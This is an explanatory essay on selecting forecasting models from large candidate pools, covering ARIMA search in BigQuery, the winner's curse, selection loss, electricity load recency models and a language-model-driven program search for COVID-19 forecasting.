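Google reached a similar conclusion about the ARIMA search in its data warehouse, BigQuery. *ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that first removes holiday effects, outliers, seasonal patterns and sudden level shifts from a series. The system then fits a non-seasonal ARIMA model to what is left, mainly the trend, choosing the orders by AIC. It adds the seasonal and holiday effects back to make the forecast.

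The user can set the maximum of $p+q$ from 1 to 5. According to Google Cloud's *The CREATE MODEL statement for ARIMA_PLUS models*, these settings give 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21 candidate models, or twice as many when the series needs one round of differencing. The pools are small because they include no seasonal orders.

Cheng and colleagues tested the setting on the 42 datasets of the Monash forecasting repository, a public collection of data recorded at intervals from ten minutes to a year. A wider search took much longer and slightly raised the average MASE, so they made 2 the default. They offer two explanations. One is that the search optimises only the trend component, and the best model for that component may not give the best forecast once the system recombines the components. The other is that AIC does not directly measure forecast accuracy.

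The explanation about the trend component can't account for the ARIMA results of Petropoulos and colleagues, because their models handled trend and seasonality together. The explanation about AIC could apply to both studies, since AICc is a version of AIC.

The two studies share some data, because the Monash repository includes the monthly series from M, M3 and M4. These make up only three of the 42 datasets, so Google's result comes mostly from other series, but they allow a comparison of the two studies on the same data. Cheng and colleagues list average errors for each dataset, and weighting those for the three shared datasets by the number of series gives a MASE of 0.940 for Google's system with a maximum order of 2. The ARIMA search at $K=2$ scored 0.938 on the same series. For exponential smoothing, the same calculation gives 0.947, which matches the score of the 15-model pool.

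Google Cloud's *Scale an ARIMA_PLUS univariate time series model to millions of time series* forecasts daily trips from 383 bike-share stations in New York. With a maximum order of 5, the search took about 15 minutes and the average percentage error over the following week was 34.7%. With a maximum order of 2, it took about two minutes and the error was 33.4%. The tutorial presents this as evidence that the smaller search is more accurate, but later calls a larger difference, between 33.4% and 35.2%, statistically insignificant. By that standard, the two searches were about equally accurate, although the larger one took about seven times as long.

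Google's advice on this point is inconsistent. It still tells users on the system's reference page that increasing the maximum order "increases forecast accuracy but also increases query run time". It also warns that reducing the order from 2 to 1 more than halves the running time but may slightly reduce accuracy for some series. This warning is more plausible, and Petropoulos and colleagues also found that $K=1$ was too small.

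### Very short and very long series

The harm from selection depends partly on the length of the series, and it can be large when the series is short. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares classical models with TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, on simulated series whose true ARIMA orders are known. In three scenarios with only 24 observations, selecting the orders automatically raised the error by 9.9% to 13.9%, compared with using the true orders and estimating only the parameters. That is around ten times the difference between $K=4$ and $K=8$ in the experiment with 210-month series. The two figures measure different things, because the simulation compares selection with knowing the true orders, while the experiment compares a large pool with a smaller one.

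A wider search can help. In *Distributed ARIMA models for ultra-long time series*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) forecast ten hourly series of electricity demand in New England over four months, using about 120,000 observations per series to fit the models. They began with an exhaustive search that allowed up to five terms in total, then raised the limit in steps to ten.

The widest search reduced MASE from 1.430 to 1.409, or 1.5%, and nearly all of this gain came from raising the limit from five terms to seven. The interval score improved much more, from 19.7 to 13.7, mostly after the search allowed more seasonal terms. Search time rose from 4.6 to 118 minutes per series, even with 30 cores.

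Wang and colleagues also split each series into 150 pieces of about 800 hours, fitted an ARIMA model to each piece and combined the results into one forecast. This was faster than fitting one model to the whole series and gave more accurate point forecasts. But widening the search made the split method's point forecasts less accurate, raising MASE from 1.297 to 1.335, although it again improved the intervals. The researchers suspect that the larger models overfitted the short pieces. The results with and without splitting are both imprecise, because the study used only ten series from one region and a single test period. But both came from the same electricity data, so a difference between datasets can't explain why widening the search had opposite effects on point forecasts.

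## Why the best-scoring candidate disappoints

Suppose our shop scores 15 candidates on its last 12 months of sales, and that each would have an average error of 10% next year. Their scores will still differ, because some candidates happen to suit those 12 months. If the scores vary independently by chance around 10%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of the 15 will be about 8.3%. The shop will pick that model and plan for an error of 8.3%, but its average error next year will be 10%.

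The gap of 1.7 points is the optimism in the winner's score. Choosing that candidate did not make the forecasts worse, since any other would have done equally badly. Suppose instead that the shop has two candidates, with true errors of 10% and 12%, which happen to score 12.5% and 12%. It picks the second, whose score equals its true error, but whose forecasts are two points worse than the first model's, a difference called the *selection loss*.

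McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, simulated a case with a lot of optimism and hardly any selection loss. They generated 100 observations and compared a baseline without predictors to models with one predictor each, where only one of the predictors could be useful. The winner's score was about right with two candidates, but with 100 it was clearly too good unless the useful predictor explained more than about 9% of the variation in the outcome. The winner still predicted new data almost as well as the best candidate, however strong the useful predictor was.

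Optimism can do harm even then, if someone relies on the score. A shop that sets its safety stock for an error of 8.3% will run out more often than it planned. Researchers make a similar mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a decade of the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated a policy's benefit with a model fitted to data, a method known to overstate the benefit. This kind of optimism is also called the *winner's curse*.

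### Skill and luck in the winning score

The size of both effects depends on how much the candidates really differ and how noisy their scores are. Let a candidate's true quality be its percentage improvement in accuracy over the average candidate, and suppose this quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$. The candidate's score is its true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of that quality.

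The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. Write $m_N$ for the average value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for $N=5$, 2.25 for $N=50$ and 3.04 for $N=500$. The best of $N$ scores then promises, on average,

$$\text{apparent gain} = \sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\; m_N$$

Only part of this gain is real. True quality accounts for a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the variance in the scores, and with normal distributions a candidate's expected quality is that same share of its score. Multiplying the apparent gain by this share gives

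$$\text{true gain} = \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\; m_N$$

The difference between the two gains is the optimism. A selector that could see true quality would gain $\tau\, m_N$, and the amount by which the true gain falls short of this is the selection loss. With $\tau=3$ and $\sigma=4$, the results in percentage points are:

| Candidates | Apparent gain | True gain | Optimism | Best candidate's gain | Selection loss |
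|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 15.2 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 3.6 |

Barely a third of the apparent gain is real, whatever the pool size. A larger pool still improves the forecast, because the best candidate in the pool improves faster than the selection loss grows. But the returns shrink quickly. The first 45 extra candidates add about 2 points of true gain, and the next 450 add about 1.4.

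Optimism is smaller when the candidates really differ. With 50 candidates and the same noise, raising $\tau$ from 3 to 8 cuts optimism from 7.2 points to 4.0. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that expected disappointment also falls in simulations of decisions in general as the true values of the options move apart.

Noise affects which candidate is chosen only if it differs between candidates. If an unusual order in December worsens every candidate's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Closely related models have similar underlying accuracy and share most of their noise, so 495 ARIMA models behave like a much smaller number of independent candidates. This is one reason to expect a large pool to produce smaller gains and losses in practice than in the table.

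### When extra candidates make the forecast worse

The normal model assumes that new candidates are as good on average as the old ones. A forecaster who starts with the most plausible models and then adds less plausible ones breaks this assumption.

Take one sound model with a known loss of 1.00, where loss is any measure of forecast error. Add $N$ models whose true loss is 1.10 and whose scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. One of these models beats the sound one only if luck improves its score by more than 0.10, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of them does so is

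$$1-(1-0.0228)^N$$

| Worse models added | Chance that one wins | Expected loss of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.002 |
| 5 | 11% | 1.011 |
| 20 | 37% | 1.037 |
| 50 | 68% | 1.068 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.090 |

With 100 additions, the search has usually made the forecast 10% worse. It appears to have improved on the sound model by 2.5%, because the best of the additions' scores averages about 0.975.

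The damage can't exceed the difference in quality between the models, however many candidates the forecaster adds. If the extra models had a true loss of 1.01, the forecaster would select them even more often, but they could raise the expected loss by at most 1%. That fits the shallow ARIMA curve in the experiment by Petropoulos and colleagues, where large models were often selected but reduced accuracy only slightly. The multiplicative trends in their exponential smoothing pools did much more harm because a few forecasts became extremely large.

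Scoring the models on more data helps. Four times as many independent observations would halve the noise to 0.025, so a worse model would need four standard deviations of luck to win. With 100 worse models in the pool, the chance that one wins would fall from 90% to 0.3%.

### What a hold-out sample can guarantee

Both calculations assume normal noise of a known size. A standard result from learning theory needs neither assumption. If the forecaster chooses among $N$ fitted models by their average loss on $n$ held-out observations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

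$$\text{winner's true loss} \le \text{best candidate's true loss} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The last term is an upper bound on the selection loss. Ng derives it in *CS229 Lecture notes* for classifiers, which are either right or wrong on each observation, but the argument works for any loss between 0 and 1.

1. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average loss over $n$ observations is more than $\gamma$ away from the true loss. That chance is at most $2e^{-2\gamma^2 n}$.
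2. The chance that this happens to at least one of $N$ models is at most $N$ times as large. Setting $2Ne^{-2\gamma^2 n}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving gives $\gamma=\sqrt{\ln(2N/\delta)/(2n)}$.
3. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every score is within $\gamma$ of the truth. The winner's true loss is at most its score plus $\gamma$. Its score is no worse than the best candidate's, or it would not have won, and the best candidate's score is at most its true loss plus $\gamma$. The two errors add up to $2\gamma$.

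For $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 held-out observations, the ceiling is 0.103 with five candidates, 0.123 with 50 and 0.141 with 500. For the shop, with 15 candidates and 12 held-out months, the ceiling is 1.03, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the logarithm of $N$. Between $K=4$ and $K=8$, the ARIMA search grows from 70 candidates to 495, and its measured computing time rose 60-fold. The same increase in candidates would raise the ceiling by only 12%, which 25% more data would cancel. With 1,000 held-out observations and regression models built from every subset of the predictors, going from 20 predictors to 30 raises the ceiling from 0.187 to 0.221 and the search time from 17 minutes to 12 days. On this evidence, a forecaster with plenty of independent data will run out of computing time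 long before the number of candidates makes selection unreliable.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent observations, which forecasters rarely have. A model that forecasts too low in March will often do so in April as well. Suppose the correlation between one period's loss and the next is 0.5, and that it halves with each further period. For estimating the average loss, 1,000 such observations are about as informative as 333 independent ones. As a rough guide, using 333 in the formula raises the ceiling for 50 candidates from 0.123 to 0.214.

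Rolling-origin validation can make a sample look larger than it is. In Svetunkov's example from section 1, eight origins give 24 forecast errors, but these cover only ten distinct observations, and one unusual month can count three times in the score.

The proof also requires the future to follow the same distribution as the hold-out sample, so the guarantee fails after a lasting shift in demand. The forecaster must fix the set of candidates before seeing their scores. Losses must have an upper limit, so the proof doesn't cover forecasts whose errors can grow indefinitely.

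### Why a penalty for parameters does not cover the search

The penalty in AIC and similar criteria does not depend on how many models the software compared, so a model gets the same AIC whether it was the only candidate or the best of 495.

Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, measures what this leaves out. The *degrees of freedom* of a fitting procedure are

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

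where $\hat y_i$ is the fitted value for observation $y_i$, and $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the noise in the data. The covariance shows how far the fitted values would follow the noise if the same process produced the data again. For a regression on $k$ predictors chosen in advance, df is simply $k$. The expected gap between the total squared error on new data and on the data used for fitting is $2\sigma^2\,\text{df}$, so a penalty of 2 per parameter is right for a model that nobody had to search for.

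Counting a model's predictors understates its degrees of freedom when the software chose those predictors by looking at the data. Tibshirani simulated a search through all subsets of 10 possible predictors, using 20 observations. When the selected model contained slightly fewer than three predictors on average, the procedure used about nine degrees of freedom. He calls the extra six or so the *search degrees of freedom*.

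He also derives an exact formula for uncorrelated predictors. With 100 irrelevant predictors, the search can use up nearly 50 extra degrees of freedom when the model keeps about 32 of them. For 100 observations and a known noise variance of 1, the formula gives the following averages under the AIC and BIC penalties.

| Criterion | Predictors kept | Search degrees of freedom | Total | Optimism | Penalty |
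|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 15.7 | 41.5 | 57.2 | 114 | 31 |
| BIC | 3.2 | 17.1 | 20.3 | 41 | 15 |

BIC's heavier penalty keeps out most of the useless predictors, which reduces the effect of the search, but neither penalty comes close to the actual optimism.

The extra degrees of freedom depend more on near-ties than on the size of the pool. When Tibshirani made 10 of the 100 predictors very strong, a search that kept 10 predictors used almost no extra degrees of freedom, because it chose the same 10 whatever the noise. A search that kept five used more than 30 extra, because many groups of five were about equally good. Shrinking the coefficients can offset the degrees of freedom that the search adds. The lasso, a regression method that selects predictors while pulling their coefficients towards zero, has degrees of freedom equal to the average number of predictors it keeps.

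Counting parameters also ignores the form of a model's equations. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) point out in *The bias bias* that, because of this form, two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how many patterns they can fit. For example, AICc penalises an additive and a multiplicative trend equally because they have the same number of parameters. Brighton and Gigerenzer also criticise the widespread belief that more computation always makes predictions more accurate, which they see as a symptom of paying too little attention to variance, meaning how much a model's predictions change from one sample to another.

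### When the luck itself does damage

In the normal model, luck raises the winner's score without affecting its forecasts. That is reasonable for scores from held-out data but too optimistic for AIC and related criteria, which score a model on the data used to fit it. With these criteria, a lucky score often means that the parameter estimates have fitted noise, which makes the forecasts worse.

Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, shows that under fairly general conditions the two effects are equal in size. His simplest example is estimating an average. Because of noise, the sample average differs from the true one. Using the sample average instead of the true one reduces the total squared error on the sample by some amount, and raises the expected total on a new sample of the same size by exactly that amount. Hansen calls this part of a model's score "deceptive noise",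 to distinguish it from ordinary noise, which only blurs the ranking.

He then considers models that each have one useless predictor. With one candidate, AIC gives an almost unbiased estimate of performance on new data. The best AIC among five candidates is too good by 3.57 points, and the best among 20 is too good by 7.79, although the penalty for the model's single parameter is only 2. With 20 candidates, the model with the best AIC has a total squared error on new data about 4% higher than that of a candidate picked at random. The model with the *worst* AIC forecasts best, because its estimated coefficient is closest to the true value of zero. So choosing between equally good models doesn't make forecasts worse only if the models are still equally good after estimation.

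Hansen also tried this on American economic data. He forecast each of 131 series a year ahead with a small benchmark model, then added whichever of 260 extra predictors most improved the fit between 1960 and 1994. All 260 enlarged models have the same number of parameters, so AIC would also pick the one that fits best. In the nine series he reports in detail, the extra predictor always improved the fit, but it made the errors in later years larger for seven of them. For the unemployment rate, the mean squared error fell from 1.02 to 0.55 on the earlier data and rose from 0.26 to 0.56 on the later data.

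The economy may also have changed after 1994, which would spoil even a real relationship. Another of his examples avoids this problem by fitting models of five interest rates to the odd months and testing them on the even months, and vice versa. In both halves, AIC chose models with 10 months of lags and BIC chose models with one or two. Models with two months of lags did best when tested on the other half.

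Hansen calls the winner's curse "a knockout blow" to AIC and similar criteria when there are many models to choose from, which overstates its effect in automatic forecasting. In the ARIMA experiment, AICc chose among 495 order combinations and lost about 1% in accuracy compared with choosing among 70. Hansen's example with useless predictors is close to the worst case, because the data contain nothing for the search to find.

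### Correcting the winner's score

The direct way to correct this optimism is to repeat the whole selection inside a second round of validation, so that some data always stay out of both the fitting and the choice. This is called *nested cross-validation*. With ten splits of the data at each level, each candidate needs about 100 fits instead of ten. McLatchie and Vehtari propose a correction that uses only the scores the software has already computed.

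They use leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others and adds up the logarithms of the probability densities that the model gave to the observed values. Higher scores are better.

1. Subtract the score of a simple baseline model from each candidate's score.
2. Suppose that no candidate is truly better than the baseline, so that the differences are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero.
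3. Estimate the spread $\hat\sigma$ of that distribution from the differences above the median. The upper half matters most for the maximum, and the distribution tends to be lopsided.
4. Calculate how large the best of $N$ differences would be by luck alone. The authors use an approximation by Gunnar Blom for the expected maximum, $S_N=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{2N}\right)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. This gives 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09 for 5, 50 and 500 candidates, deliberately a little above the exact values of $m_N$.
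5. If the winner's difference is larger than $S_N\hat\sigma$, leave it alone. If it is smaller, treat it as luck and subtract $1.5\,S_N\hat\sigma$.

Suppose 50 candidates have a spread of 2, so the threshold is about 4.7. A winner that beats the baseline by 8 keeps that lead, but one that beats it by 3.5 ends up at about −3.5, so it will probably predict worse than the baseline.

The factor of 1.5 is used because cross-validation scores and true performance can be negatively correlated, much as in Hansen's analysis. The value is based on a correlation of about −0.8 that Sumio Watanabe found in a single example, and McLatchie and Vehtari also try factors of 1 and 2. The correction also jumps at the threshold. In the example, it changes a difference of 4.6 to −2.4 but leaves a difference of 4.7 unchanged. Unlike the formal tests of a winner, the threshold has no stated error rate, so it is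 best seen as a quick warning that the search may have found no real improvement.

The correction is meant mainly for *forward search*, which starts from the baseline and adds the best remaining predictor at each step. The stopping rule corrects the improvement at every step, adds up the corrected improvements and stops where the total is highest. In simulations with 100 predictors, 15 of them relevant, the rule located the point where further predictors stopped helping. The correction underestimated the optimism somewhat with 100 observations, and there was little optimism to correct with 400. On four real datasets, the rule chose smaller models that predicted better than those chosen by stopping at the highest uncorrected score, though it overcorrected on one of them. The correction added seconds or minutes to a search that could take hours.

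None of these tests used time series, but McLatchie and Vehtari suggest that the method would also work with validation on future observations. The assumption of independent differences is a bigger concern for a pool of forecasting models. Neighbouring ARIMA models make nearly the same forecasts, and McLatchie and Vehtari expect their formula to underestimate the optimism when candidates make similar predictions. They also provide a check for whether the distribution of scores has such a heavy upper tail that its variance may be infinite. The check needs at least ten candidates, and if it finds this problem, they recommend going back to nested cross-validation or a similarly slow method.

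### Selection loss in practice

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, measured selection loss on 3,111 series, most of them daily series from the M4 competition. They compared 50 autoregressive models on each series. These models predict the next value from recent ones using methods such as random forests, neural networks and penalised linear regression. They used each of ten validation methods to select a model on the first 70% of each series, then tested all 50 models on the remaining 30%.

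The validation methods picked the model that did best on the final 30% only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for picking at random. But the selection loss was usually small, with a median of 0.28% for the best methods and 0.58% for the worst, a single hold-out. Many of the 50 models must therefore have been almost equally accurate.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem a little. The model with the lowest error on the final 30% also leads partly by luck, so some of the choices counted as wrong may have been right. But medians don't show the bad cases, and every validation method led to large losses on some series.

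Series length made more difference than the validation method, apart from the single hold-out. The median loss was between 1.19% and 2.25% for the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, and between 0.24% and 0.51% for longer series. Using ten splits instead of a single hold-out roughly halved the loss in both groups, but required fitting each candidate up to ten times.

The study also shows that a poor estimate of accuracy can still be a good basis for choosing a model. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the observations, so a model may train on Tuesday and Thursday and then predict Wednesday. Cerqueira and colleagues had found in earlier work on 174 series that it was the worst method for estimating the size of a model's errors. When used for selection in this study, it had a median loss of 0.32%, within 0.04 percentage points of the best methods. If a method understates every candidate's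 error by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

Selection loss can be much larger on the short series that businesses often have. In *Foundation or Formula?*, the simulation study from section 3, automatic ARIMA was fitted to series of 24 observations and had errors 9.9% to 13.9% higher than a version given the true orders. The study used 200 series from each of three non-seasonal processes. Its stepwise search allowed at most five autoregressive and moving-average terms and ranked the models by AICc.

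Only part of that loss comes from comparing too many candidates. The software also uses a statistical test to decide whether to difference the series, and 24 observations give that test little information. With so little data, a model that is too simple can forecast better than one with the true orders, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. The loss could therefore be even larger if measured against the best candidate in the pool.

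The loss was large enough to change which method was more accurate. On the two simplest of these processes, the pretrained model TimesFM-3 was at least as accurate as automatic ARIMA in seven of eight combinations of process and series length. When ARIMA was given the true orders, it was more accurate than TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations with data from an ARIMA process, including all three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations.

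## When a larger pool improves the forecast

The error of the model that a program selects has two parts:

$$\text{selected model's error} = \text{best candidate's error} + \text{selection loss}$$

If our shop keeps its old candidates and adds new ones, the best candidate's error can only fall or stay the same. Selection loss usually rises, because there are more candidates the selector could wrongly pick. The larger pool improves the forecast when the best candidate's error falls by more than selection loss rises. In the normal model of section 4, for example, going from five candidates to 50 lowered the best candidate's error by 3.2 points and raised selection loss by 1.3 points.

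Suppose the shop sells sunscreen and has only tried models without seasonality. The best of them has an error of 30%, and selection loss adds one point. Adding seasonal models lowers the best error to 15%. Even if selection loss triples to three points, the shop's error falls from 31% to 18%. A second batch of seasonal models would help much less, since the first already captured the summer peak. In the ARIMA experiment, MASE similarly fell from 0.962 at $K=1$ to 0.931 at $K=4$ and then rose slightly.

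A larger pool is most likely to help when the new candidates capture a pattern that the old ones miss. It also helps to have enough evidence to identify the better model. That evidence can come from a long series, a strong signal or many series scored together.

### Past temperatures in electricity forecasting

Electricity demand depends on the current temperature and on the temperature over the preceding hours, partly because buildings take time to heat up and cool down. Forecasters call the influence of those earlier hours the *recency effect*, and a model that contains only the current temperature leaves it out.

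*Electric load forecasting with recency effect* (Wang, Liu and Hong, 2015) searched for the number of past temperatures to include. The benchmark regresses load on a trend, the hour, the weekday, the month and the current temperature. Temperature enters as a cubic curve whose shape can vary with the hour and the month. The larger models add temperatures from preceding hours and daily averages from preceding days, each with its own curve. Each added temperature brings 105 coefficients, because each of the curve's three powers has a basic effect, 23 adjustments for the hour and 11 for the month. The largest models had thousands of variables, and Hong (2015) wrote on his blog that estimating them took much longer than thinking them up.

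The search reduced forecast error on data from a 2012 forecasting competition. For total demand, the average percentage error fell from 5.22% to 4.27% (an 18% reduction) at a horizon of one year and from 4.88% to 3.86% (a 21% reduction) at one day, according to the review *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem to select load forecasting techniques and methodologies* (2019). The larger models improved the one-year forecasts in 17 of 18 individual zones, but the one-day forecasts in only 12.

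Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, ran a similar search for three supply areas of an American utility. The 100 models in the pool used up to 24 past hours and up to three daily averages. Li fitted the models to data from 2013 and 2014, selected among them using data from 2015 and 2016, and tested on data from 2017 and 2018. The validation errors below are for models with one daily average in the largest area.

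| Past hours included | Error with actual temperatures | Error with forecast temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.771% | 5.813% |
| 1 | 3.512% | 5.738% |
| 3 | 3.343% | 5.737% |
| 6 | 3.301% | 5.839% |
| 10 | 3.294% | 6.003% |
| 24 | 3.375% | 6.255% |

A utility forecasting tomorrow's demand has only forecast temperatures, and each past hour added to the model brings in another temperature error, so the model with three past hours is the most accurate. Most studies instead select models using the temperatures that actually occurred, and with those the model with ten past hours is the most accurate.

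In the test years, with forecast temperatures, the selected ten-hour model had an error of 5.844%, while the three-hour model had 5.476%, the lowest of all 100. The difference of 0.368 percentage points is the selection loss. Chance may explain little of that loss, because the selection score measured performance on an easier task than the real one. More validation data of the same kind wouldn't have fixed that. Selecting with forecast temperatures also reduced the error by 1.8% in the second area, but increased it by 0.8% in the third.

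Li's ten-hour model has about 1,400 coefficients, which is feasible only because two years of hourly data contain about 17,500 observations. *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) uses a recency model as a benchmark. The best combination of past hours and daily averages for that model changed from year to year, so the result of one search doesn't hold indefinitely.

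Better candidates can also improve the forecast without a larger pool. *HOPS* (2025) added high-order polynomials to the recency model and chose the past temperatures the same way as before. The average error fell from 3.66% to 3.35%.

### Long series

A useless parameter does less harm when there are more data to estimate it. In a simple regression, each useless parameter raises the expected squared error by roughly $1/n$ of the noise variance, where $n$ is the number of observations. In the electricity study from section 3, Wang and colleagues had about 120,000 hourly observations per series, so a useless parameter should have added almost nothing to the expected error.

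They widened the ARIMA search by raising the limits on $p$ and $q$, on the seasonal orders $P$ and $Q$, and on the sum of all four. The fourth column below shows the number of order combinations that each set of limits allows.

| Limit on $p$, $q$ | Limit on $P$, $Q$ | Limit on sum | Combinations | MASE | MSIS | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 96 | 1.430 | 19.7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 185 | 1.410 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
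| 6 | 3 | 7 | 258 | 1.413 | 15.4 | 21.1 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 526 | 1.413 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| 7 | 4 | 10 | 720 | 1.409 | 13.7 | 111.3 |

The number of candidate models is a poor predictor of how much the forecast will improve. Increasing the pool from 258 combinations to 526 more than tripled the computing time and improved neither score, while a further increase to 720 cut the interval score by 13%. That gain came from adding a fourth seasonal term, which lets the model use demand from the same hour four days earlier. Raising the limit on $p$ and $q$ to seven without adding that term had no effect on accuracy.

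When Wang and colleagues split each series into short pieces, the wider search made point forecasts worse. More than half of that harm came from allowing a third seasonal term, which raised MASE from 1.298 to 1.324. The same change improved the interval score from 15.1 to 12.6, so whether the larger pool was better depends on whether the utility needs point forecasts or intervals. Splitting the series mattered more for point forecasts than any of these limits on the search, since the worst MASE with splitting, 1.338, was better than the best without it.

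### One choice for all hours

Making one choice for many series, or for many parts of one series, also bases that choice on more data. Liu (2015), in *Combining sister load forecasts*, a thesis from Hong's research group, tested this with 392 combinations of past hours and daily averages. Liu used data from 2008 to choose either one combination for the whole day or a separate one for each of the 24 hours, then tested the choices on data from 2009. A separate combination can suit its hour better, but it is chosen using only 366 validation observations instead of 8,784.

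| Training data | Coefficients | Test error, one choice | Test error, 24 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Same for all hours | 5.013% | 5.408% |
| 3 years | Separate for each hour | 5.203% | 5.232% |
| 2 years | Same for all hours | 5.481% | 5.446% |
| 2 years | Separate for each hour | 5.144% | 5.320% |

The single choice was better in three of the four comparisons and worse in the fourth by only 0.035 points. These results come from one data set and one test year, so the smaller differences may mean little.

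The model in the top left of the table had an error of 4.575% in 2008, 19% lower than that of the benchmark that doesn't use past temperatures. Its error was higher in 2009. Part of the increase is probably because the 2008 figure was too low an estimate of the model's error on new data, but 2009 may also have been harder to forecast.

### Starting with too many variables

Economists often don't know which variables belong in a model. *General-to-specific* selection starts with a regression that contains every plausible variable and lag, then removes variables whose coefficients are not statistically significant. David Hendry, Hans-Martin Krolzig, Jennifer Castle and Jurgen Doornik helped automate this method in software. The software tries several paths because the order of removal can affect the result. As it removes variables, it tests whether the smaller model still describes the data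 adequately, for instance by looking for patterns in the model's errors.

Hendry and his co-authors distinguish the *cost of inference* from the *cost of search*. The cost of inference is the loss that arises even when someone starts with exactly the right variables, because they don't know the variables are right, still have to test them, and will sometimes drop one that matters. The cost of search is the additional loss from starting with a larger set.

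Suppose a forecaster has 2,000 observations and ten true predictors, each with a coefficient three standard errors from zero. The other candidates are useless, none of the predictors are correlated, and the noise variance is known. The forecaster tests every coefficient once and keeps the significant ones. The last column gives the average increase in squared forecast error over a forecast that uses the true coefficients.

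| Starting set | Significance level | True predictors kept | Useless predictors kept | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 true predictors | No test | 10 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10 true predictors | 1% | 6.6 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 100 candidates | 1% | 6.6 | 0.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 candidates | 1% | 6.6 | 9.9 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 candidates | 0.1% | 3.9 | 1.0 | 3.6% |

The forecast loses 1.3 points when the ten true predictors have to be tested. It loses only another 0.4 when 90 useless candidates are added, because a test at the 1% level lets so few of them through. This is essentially why advocates of the method consider the loss from searching modest. With 1,000 candidates, the loss from searching exceeds the loss from testing the true predictors unless the forecaster makes the test stricter, and a stricter test rejects most of the true predictors.

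This dilemma is much smaller when the signal is stronger. If the true coefficients were five standard errors from zero, the 0.1% test would keep 9.6 of the ten on average, and the extra error with 1,000 candidates would be 1.6%. Leaving out a single predictor of that strength would add 1.25% to the error, about three times as much as searching through 90 useless ones. A forecaster who suspects that the small model lacks something important therefore has good reason to start with the large one.

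The loss of accuracy is small only because the test is strict. With uncorrelated predictors, choosing by AIC amounts to testing at a significance level of about 16%, which is why AIC kept 15.7 of 100 useless predictors in Tibshirani's example in section 4. The calculation also favors the method by assuming uncorrelated predictors, because when two predictors move together, the data may not show which one matters.

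Advocates of a large starting set also point out that it can include possible breaks in the series. With 200 months of data, the software can add 200 indicator variables, one for each month, equal to 1 in that month and 0 in all others. It has to add them in blocks because a regression can't estimate more coefficients than it has observations. At the 1% level, about two indicators will survive by chance if nothing unusual happened. A long run of significant indicators with the same sign points to a shift in level, which would distort the other coefficients if the model left it out.

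But a model that describes the past well can forecast badly after a new shift, as Hendry and Michael Clements have argued. Suppose a product sells about 100 units a month for ten years, then a competitor arrives and sales drop to 70. A model that has learned the old average will keep forecasting a return towards 100. A naive rule that repeats last month's sales will miss by 30 units once and then be roughly right. The naive rule is now the best candidate, but the selector's scores all come from before the shift, so it keeps the model that learned the old average. An indicator can't solve this in the first month, because a temporary dip and a lasting fall still look the same.

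### Searching over programs

In all these searches, people specified the candidates in advance. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system called ERA in which a language model writes the candidates during the search. The model receives a description of the task, an existing program and its score, and writes a new version. The system runs the new program on validation data, records its score and picks a program to revise next. It picks the one with the highest value of

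$$r_u + \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{V}}{1+v_u}$$

Here $r_u$ is a score based on program $u$'s rank, $M$ is the number of programs so far, $v_u$ counts $u$ and all its descendants, and $V$ is the sum of these counts over all programs. The first term is larger for good programs, and the second is larger for programs the search has rarely revised. Every earlier program stays available, so the search can go back when a line of revisions stops improving. Scores usually levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

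One task was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates, combines such forecasts from dozens of teams into an ensemble. For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA searched 2,000 programs, chose one by its score on the previous six weeks, and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. ERA's average error, on a measure that covers the whole range of likely outcomes, was 26, compared with 29 for the Hub's ensemble.

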